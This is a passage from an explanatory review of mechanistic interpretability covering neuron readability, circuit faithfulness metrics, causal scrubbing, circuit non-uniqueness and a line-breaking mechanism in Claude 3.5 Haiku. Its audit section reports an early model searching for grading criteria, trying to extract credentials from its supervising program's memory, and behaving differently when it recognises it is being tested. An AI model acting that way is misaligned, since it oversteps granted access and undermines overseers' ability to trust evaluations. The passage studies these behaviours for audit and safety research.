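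A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron does on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, uses this test. AI agents write the descriptions, and the tests include using a description to detect which texts activate a neuron, to simulate its activations, and to write new text that should activate it. The paper also sorts a neuron's activations into modes according to the small circuit it takes part in each time. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. To guard against descriptions flexible enough to fit anything, the paper compares neurons with random directions. It concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

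Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide support from outside Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examine what activates a neuron and use the Jacobian lens to read what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

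In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron can still mean different things on different inputs, which can be as unlike as a password cracker and a Gospel. But circuit tracing mainly requires knowing what a neuron does on the prompt being studied, so this finding removes much of the difficulty.

Readable neurons also don't imply that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, is that understanding part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could look harmless but contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. The same objection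 applies to learned features, which already leave part of the computation unexplained in error nodes.

Neurons look useful for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Given these results and the compute needed to train a CLT, it seems reasonable to try neurons first when nobody has trained transcoders for a model. The broader case against superposition is weaker because it depends on a preliminary audit and a disputed definition of what counts as a single meaning.

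### Models trained to have few connections

Another option is to change the model instead of the units. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Sparse weights limit which parts of the model can affect each other on any text, whereas SAEs and transcoders limit how many features are active on a given text.

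A rough calculation shows how much this could simplify a circuit. In GPT-2 small, a neuron reads from and writes to all 768 entries of the residual stream, so it has a direct connection to all 3,072 neurons in the next MLP layer. If 99% of the weights were zero, each neuron would read from about 8 entries and write to about 8. With the remaining weights placed at random, two neurons in successive layers would share an entry only about 8% of the time. Each neuron would then connect directly to roughly 250 neurons in the next layer instead of 3,072, even before any ablation or patching.

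Such a circuit also needs no substitute model, so there are no error nodes and no second mechanism to confuse with the model's own. However, researchers have to train the model this way from the beginning, and the restriction on its weights may make it less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. Its circuits may also differ from those of a model trained without the restriction. For a model already in use, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers still have to work with its neurons or with features learned from its activations.

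## Judging whether a circuit is right

A circuit search returns a circuit even when the search has gone wrong, so the result needs separate tests. Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit for faithfulness (whether it reproduces the model's behaviour), completeness (whether it contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether every part of it is needed).

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

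Let m(C) be the mean logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit C. Let m(M) be the full model's logit difference and m(∅) the one that remains after ablating everything. Mueller and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 if it has the same logit difference as the full model.

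To test completeness, one removes the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the full model, which should then still agree:

incompleteness = largest value over K of | m(C without K) − m(M without K) |

For minimality, every part v of the circuit should matter under at least some conditions:

importance of v = largest value over K of | m(C without K) − m(C without K and v) |

The OR gate described earlier, where either A or B is enough to output 1, shows which failure each test detects.

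| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and a head that does nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit gives the right output, but if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1. In the second circuit, removing A changes the output only if B has also been removed, which is why the minimality formula includes K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers search for the worst cases or test a sample.

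### One circuit, two scores

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.05. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.05 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.85. With a different ablation, the same circuit might have a logit difference of 1.0 and the fully ablated model −1.5, which gives a faithfulness of (1.0 + 1.5) / (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.5.

The floor can be negative because some ablations insert evidence for a wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example in which a model has to choose which of three sports an athlete plays. After mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead replaced the activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0%.

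They list six choices that affect such scores: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, what to replace them with, at which token positions, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. The seven published studies they compared each used a different combination.

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections, but they ablated whole heads to get a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Prompts that mention the repeated name first scored higher than prompts that mention it second, and scores also rose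 with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the means is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, but the mean of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. The mean of ratios gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

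The indirect-object circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and argue that a good circuit's score should vary little.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) qualifies this argument. Faithfulness scores still varied widely when the search produced a separate circuit for each prompt. In one example, the measure of unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The paper attributes such poor scores mainly to how the measure interacts with the distribution of edge scores, and says missing edges are usually not the cause.

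A circuit can score badly on one prompt even when the search has ranked every edge correctly. For example, four edges might contribute 5, 5, −4.5 and −4.5 to the full model's logit difference of 1. If we add them in that order, the circuit's logit difference is 5, 10, 5.5 and finally 1, so with two edges it is ten times the full model's. A bad score on one prompt is therefore a reason to look at the raw logit differences before rejecting the circuit.

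The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but it can be left out when ablation replaces its activations with those from another prompt, because the positions are preserved.

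This explains why, as mentioned earlier, ACDC did poorly on two compiled models unless it ablated with zeros. The reference circuits were based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits based on replacement from another prompt, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly with that kind of ablation. They think the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object task, zero ablation is suited to studying how the model comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation to studying how it comes to output one of the two names rather than the other.

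### Causal scrubbing

Two researchers can agree that the same 26 heads form the circuit but disagree about what the heads do. Measuring faithfulness can't show whether either is right, because faithfulness depends only on which parts are in the circuit.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from an AI safety organisation, proposes a stricter test. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For instance, if a neuron only detects whether a number is even, its activation on 14 should work just as well on 36. The test makes such exchanges throughout the model:

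1. For each part of the circuit, state which property of the prompt its output depends on.
2. Replace that output with the part's output on a random prompt that has the same property.
3. Replace the outputs of all other parts with their outputs on any random prompt.
4. Check whether the model still performs the task as well as before.

The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on more than the position of the repeated name. If they passed on only the position, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with other names in the same positions would not change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' patching experiment happened to include this replacement, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so nearly a third of it depends on the names. Ablating everything outside the circuit would not have revealed this dependence.

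The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues think the procedure is often infeasible. Redwood Research used it to study how a small language model performs induction and how another small model checks whether parentheses are balanced.

Vague explanations also pass too easily. For example, the explanation "this head's output depends on the whole prompt" permits no exchanges, so the test can't refute it. A good result is stronger evidence when the explanation permits many exchanges.

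### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can do this, for example:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

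(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

They found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted, and they found 159 ways to match them to neurons, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

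Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it is easy to reproduce. Some of the 85 circuits also appear to be a smaller perfect circuit plus something harmless. A minimality test would remove these, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparse circuits didn't single out one explanation. The same problem appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

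### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, which is that an explanation only has to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If an explanation predicts what a model does and lets people control the model, it may not matter that other explanations exist.

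We can test this reply on an invented loan model built like the OR gate. The model approves an application if either head A, which reads the applicant's income, or head B, which reads the postcode, is active. The two heads agree on every test application, so a circuit containing either head alone reproduces every decision.

Either circuit A, which uses income, or circuit B, which uses postcode, is enough to predict the model's decisions on applications similar to the test ones. But the circuits disagree about an applicant with a low income and a favoured postcode, whom the model approves. Disabling A would not stop the model from approving the test applications, because B would still be active. An auditor who found only A might wrongly conclude that postcode plays no part.

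The reply is therefore sound for a particular use if the competing explanations agree about that use. Researchers can check this by looking for a prompt or intervention for which the explanations predict different results. The completeness test would also have worked here, because when A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the model still approves some people and the circuit approves no one.

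### Circuits from resampled data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one can repeat a search and see whether the results agree. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index:

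overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one)

| What changed between searches | Mean overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

With an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges change with the sample. The comparison is uneven because they didn't reword the prompts for the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. On that task, the circuits in one of the Llama models disagreed with the model on about 75% of prompts, so including it would probably have made the circuits look less robust to rewording.

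Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the task of completing a later year, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same Llama model, with only three edges in common. The circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. This resembles the XOR result, except that neither circuit matched the model perfectly.

Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The average can still be reliable, because even if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty to 10% of the mean. The edges that change between searches may therefore be mostly those near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues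 can't rule this out, and they note that their measure counts all edges equally, so a stable core could exist.

They also distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. More data or better estimates can reduce instability, but more data won't help if several circuits are equally right. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

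### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, so that | P(circuit scores higher) − ½ | < 0.1.
- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
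- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction, in a small model | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small model | Failed | Failed | Passed |
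| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year, in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The equivalence test can fail a circuit that closely matches the model and pass one that is far off on every prompt. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt and the circuit's is 3.4, the circuit fails completely, because the model always scores higher. But a circuit passes if its logit difference is far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

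A circuit that fails the strict tests can still have value. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with circuits built from random paths between the embeddings and the output. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But both were larger than necessary, since removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

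Measuring the damage from ablating a circuit was less informative. For these two circuits, replacing all of the model's activations with those from counterfactual prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues advise against judging a circuit by the damage alone.

### Comparing the search methods

One can also judge a search method by whether it finds a known circuit. For *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect-object task using a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above all others. A variant of EAP-IG had the highest AUC, 0.81, while random rankings scored 0.44. Patching every edge exactly, which EAP-IG approximates, scored only 0.28. The exact method is slow and was run on fewer prompts, and the effects of removing edges one at a time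 may not predict the effect of removing many together.

For ordinary models, where nobody knows the right circuit, the benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

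with k running from 0 to 1. A method whose circuits match the model at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits had twice the model's logit difference at every size, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1. CPR therefore rewards leaving out parts that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers, while CMD rewards an accurate account of the model.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams entered eight more methods. The table includes one from each team:

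| Method | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | CPR, indirect object, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 2.43 |
| Keeping edges with stable scores | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.89 |
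| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 |

Arad and colleagues consider all the submissions at least comparable to the strongest existing methods, but outside GPT-2 small this isn't true of the path method, which was close to random on Qwen. The averaging method had the highest CPR in most of its tests, but it was tested only on the two smallest models. The fifth method discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between resampled sets of prompts. Its low CMD in most tests suggests that some of the instability Méloux and colleagues measured can be avoided.

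The benchmark remains in use, for example in the 2026 papers on relevance patching and the second-order correction.

The second track tests explanations by comparing a model with an algorithm. If a model adds numbers by carrying the one, some part of its activations should represent the carry. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so swapping the second sum's carry into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With DAS, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Either the model doesn't simply carry the one, or DAS failed to isolate the carry.

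DAS performed best overall, and SAE features did no better than the plain entries of the activations. In the 2025 competition, one team improved the scores in this track, partly by using non-linear transformations. As with the alignment maps described earlier, this gain should be checked against an untrained network.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Random circuits of equal size.** Did the researchers build at least 100 from random paths, and is the circuit more faithful than nearly all of them? A high score means little if random circuits of that size also reach it.
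2. **Held-out prompts.** Did they score the circuit on names and templates that played no part in the search? They should report the spread across prompts and the raw logit differences as well as the average.
3. **Resampled and reworded prompts.** How much do the circuits overlap when the search is repeated? If the overlap is low, the claims should cover only the edges that appear nearly every time.
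4. **Several kinds of ablation.** Do the researchers give the scores of the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model for each kind? A circuit described as connections at certain positions needs a test that ablates connections at those positions. If the score is high with only one kind of ablation, the claim should name it.
5. **Matching removals.** Do the circuit and the full model respond alike when they lose the same parts? If the model copes better, the circuit is missing a backup.
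6. **A prediction made in advance.** Did the researchers write down, before running the test, which answer a particular exchange of activations should produce? The most informative exchanges are those for which a rival explanation predicts a different answer.

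## Combining the three: one complete study and the practice of model audits

Emails, source code and old documents often have a fixed line width, and a language model trained on such text learns to predict where each line ends. The model receives tokens without their character counts, so it has to work out how long the current line is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). They looked for the directions that represent the character count, removed and changed them, and traced the attention heads that compute and use them.

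In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs nine characters including the space before it, and only eight remain, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The researchers first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they didn't know that they had to distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at line breaks. They found the missing variables with an attribution graph, in which features for the count and the width activate features for the distance to the end of the line. The distance features combine with features for the planned word to predict a line break.

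### A count on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count. The researchers also found ten features that are each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, which suggests that the count has more than a single direction. They averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Combining the two or three features active at each count reproduced the curve closely.

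If the model represented the counts as 150 evenly spaced points on a straight line, either the largest activations would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take up too much of the residual stream.

A curve also lets an attention head compare two numbers. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and the head takes the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier line break. As a simplified version, put count *i* on a circle at an angle of 2*i* degrees and width *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head's matrices rotate the count by 10 degrees, the match is

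cos(2i + 10 − 2k)

which is largest when k − i = 5. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the line width. On a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i · k, which has no peak at any particular distance.

The peak on a plain circle is broad. With 15 characters remaining, the match is still cos 20°, or 0.94. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so the match falls off faster.

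Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that work much like this, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. They trained probes for each count and each width. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count probe and a width probe was never above about 0.25. After applying one boundary head's query and key matrices to the probes, they found cosines close to 1, with each count matched to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

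A single boundary head can't measure the distance, because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances in the relevant range.

Several heads also share the counting. One head in layer 0 attends to the last line break for about four tokens while writing a count of 5 to 20. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once the line break gets no attention, the head writes a count of about 40, adjusted up for long tokens and down for short ones. Combining five such heads in layer 0 gives a count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers give 0.97.

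Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, l, vary along nearly perpendicular directions. The model should break the line if

l − r > 0

which is 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin". Because the two quantities have separate directions, a flat boundary can divide the cases. The researchers placed such a boundary using average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from the model's guesses about the next word.

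### What the interventions confirmed

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers projected the count's subspace out of the activations at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, the new activation is

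h − μ_42 + μ_c

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens (with a correspondingly lower count at the first). It affected whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the curve's six dimensions. Both tests also worked for the number of characters remaining. The evidence for the final decision is the classifier's accuracy, which is an observation.

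The last test used ordinary text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. The researchers predicted that "@@" would also disturb the count in other text, so they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot came mostly from code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. This test relies only on activations that can occur in a normal run. The evidence is still partly correlational, because strings from code might also affect line breaks in another way.

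### What the study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model infers a single line width from several earlier lines. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones. They also didn't study how the model handles uncertainty about the count, words made of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They set aside the MLP layers when explaining the count because attention heads affected it about four times as much. They tested the steps separately, so there is no faithfulness score for the whole mechanism.

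The curve gives a simpler account than the ten features, which break one quantity into many interacting parts. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax". But finding the curve took a lot of researchers' time, and they could plot it only because they knew which quantity to vary and could measure it on a scale from 1 to 150. Nobody has such a scale for a concept like deception.

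Others have looked for the same representation in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found SAE features that are active over limited ranges of positions, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting. It also found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuning a model directly on the task left an average error of 4.6 characters, while training it to match an idealised helix left 7.3, so the helix may omit something the task needs.

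### What developers' audits use

Line-breaking is harmless and easy to check, but a developer auditing a new model wants to know whether it deceives users or behaves differently when tested. Developers publish such findings in system cards, which report a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, devotes about 30 pages to the model's internals.

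Most of the methods use directions. They include SAE features, vectors for emotions and personality traits computed from contrasting texts, and steering. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words, though its descriptions can include false details. Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model, so the final version may behave differently.

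Attribution graphs aren't on the card's list of recurring methods, but Anthropic had tried them two months earlier, alongside SAE features, as a practical tool for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again draws on internal representations. In its summary, Anthropic reports signs that Mythos 5 represents some reckless actions as transgressive while it carries them out, and introduces more detailed measurements of awareness of being tested.

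Audits probably favour directions largely because they are easier to apply to many transcripts. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those on which a chosen feature's activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its task. Attribution graphs take much more work per prompt, so they are better suited to a few cases that a quicker method has already picked out.

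### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of this awareness in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns with these signs, the model's text didn't mention a test. Of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, only seven showed such signs.

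These figures come mainly from the activation verbaliser. Anthropic also built a probe by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on matching prompts that described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of them is a poor measure. Their agreement on selected transcripts doesn't show which.

To find out whether the awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic subtracted three directions in separate experiments. One came from texts in which an agent does or doesn't recognise a test, one from texts about being monitored, and one from texts about behaving differently when observed. Each subtracted vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the model, roughly the most that kept the output normal. As controls, Anthropic used directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to these topics,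 such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

Subtracting the three directions made the model mention tests less often and behave moderately worse. The largest change was that it helped people with harmful requests more readily. Deception rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

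This is evidence that the good behaviour depends partly on these directions. It doesn't show how the model would behave if it never suspected a test. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows whether the intervention removed 1% of the awareness or all of it.

The directions may also represent more than test awareness. Texts about tests and monitoring might share a general sense of caution, and subtracting that could weaken refusals whether or not the model suspects a test. One could check this by subtracting the same directions while the model responds to harmful requests in conversations that show no sign of being tests. The effect also differs between models. The technology site allthings.how reports that suppressing test awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

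### A label that did not predict the effect

In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview had to submit a signed change but lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

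Anthropic found that amplifying the feature made the model search for credentials less often, the opposite of what one might expect from the feature's label. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, but in a different way. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider looking in memory and continued by ordinary means. With the feature amplified, it often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

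In Anthropic's experiment, suppressing features of this kind also reduced the aggressive search. This result does not support Astral Codex Ten's report that blocking such features made the model more aggressive.

An invented example shows how one feature can have both effects. Suppose it makes the model more likely to consider a risky action, but also more likely to refuse once it has considered it:

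| Feature strength | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Normal | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| Amplified | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

The label is accurate in every row. It is based on the texts that activate the feature, and both dangerous code and a warning about it would fit the label. As with the two features for green, the feature's effect depends on how later layers use it, which those texts don't show.

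Anthropic's proposed explanation, which resembles the table, is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, and that the judgement triggers a refusal once it is strong enough. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, which supports this explanation. But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so each of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Tracing which later features lead to the refusal would be a more direct test.

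Emotion vectors also had unexpected effects. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model spent less time reasoning before it acted. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. An auditor who chose vectors by their names to make the model safer would have made it less safe.

### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to respond to such surprises with better measurements or with a fuller account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards measurement. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training data. The probes also needed little compute. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs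 a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, though Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind worked on both projects. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in a different way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the DeepMind team in late 2025, recommends choosing problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complex only if these fail. It also allows research driven by curiosity, provided that the work has a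 time limit and ends with a proxy task to check the result.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses test awareness as its example. In Anthropic's work on an earlier Claude Sonnet model, simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, summarises him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers to deep and reliable understanding are too great.

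The Mythos Preview card contains some support for this. Anthropic tried to explain why certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common later in training. It struggled to trace the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often changed during training. However, searching the training data for key phrases sometimes identified examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

Defenders of the ambitious aim object to judging research by its immediate uses. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges that slow research with unspecified benefits is hard to justify when safety problems are urgent, but criticises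 using interpretability tools and judging them by a chosen measure instead. Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable has raised hopes that full understanding is closer than it seemed.

The historical argument is weak by itself, because it would justify almost any basic research, including research that led nowhere. The line-break study is better evidence. Simple probes and patching had failed in that study, but learned features led the researchers to the right variables and then to a mechanism that predicted the effect of "@@". However, the study covers one narrow skill that the model performs well, and many details of that skill remain unexplained. The study supports using learned features for discovery more than it supports hopes of reverse-engineering a whole model.

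The pragmatic approach has better evidence behind it for audits that must be finished before a release. Its weakness is that a good result on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. For example, steering made Mythos Preview mention tests less often, but a model can stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. Researchers could use the credentials case to compare the two approaches on equal terms. Before any steering, one group would predict the effects of several features from their labels and from tests on similar prompts, and another group would predict them from traced connections to later features. If the traced connections gave clearly better predictions on new cases, the extra work of finding mechanisms would be useful in audits.
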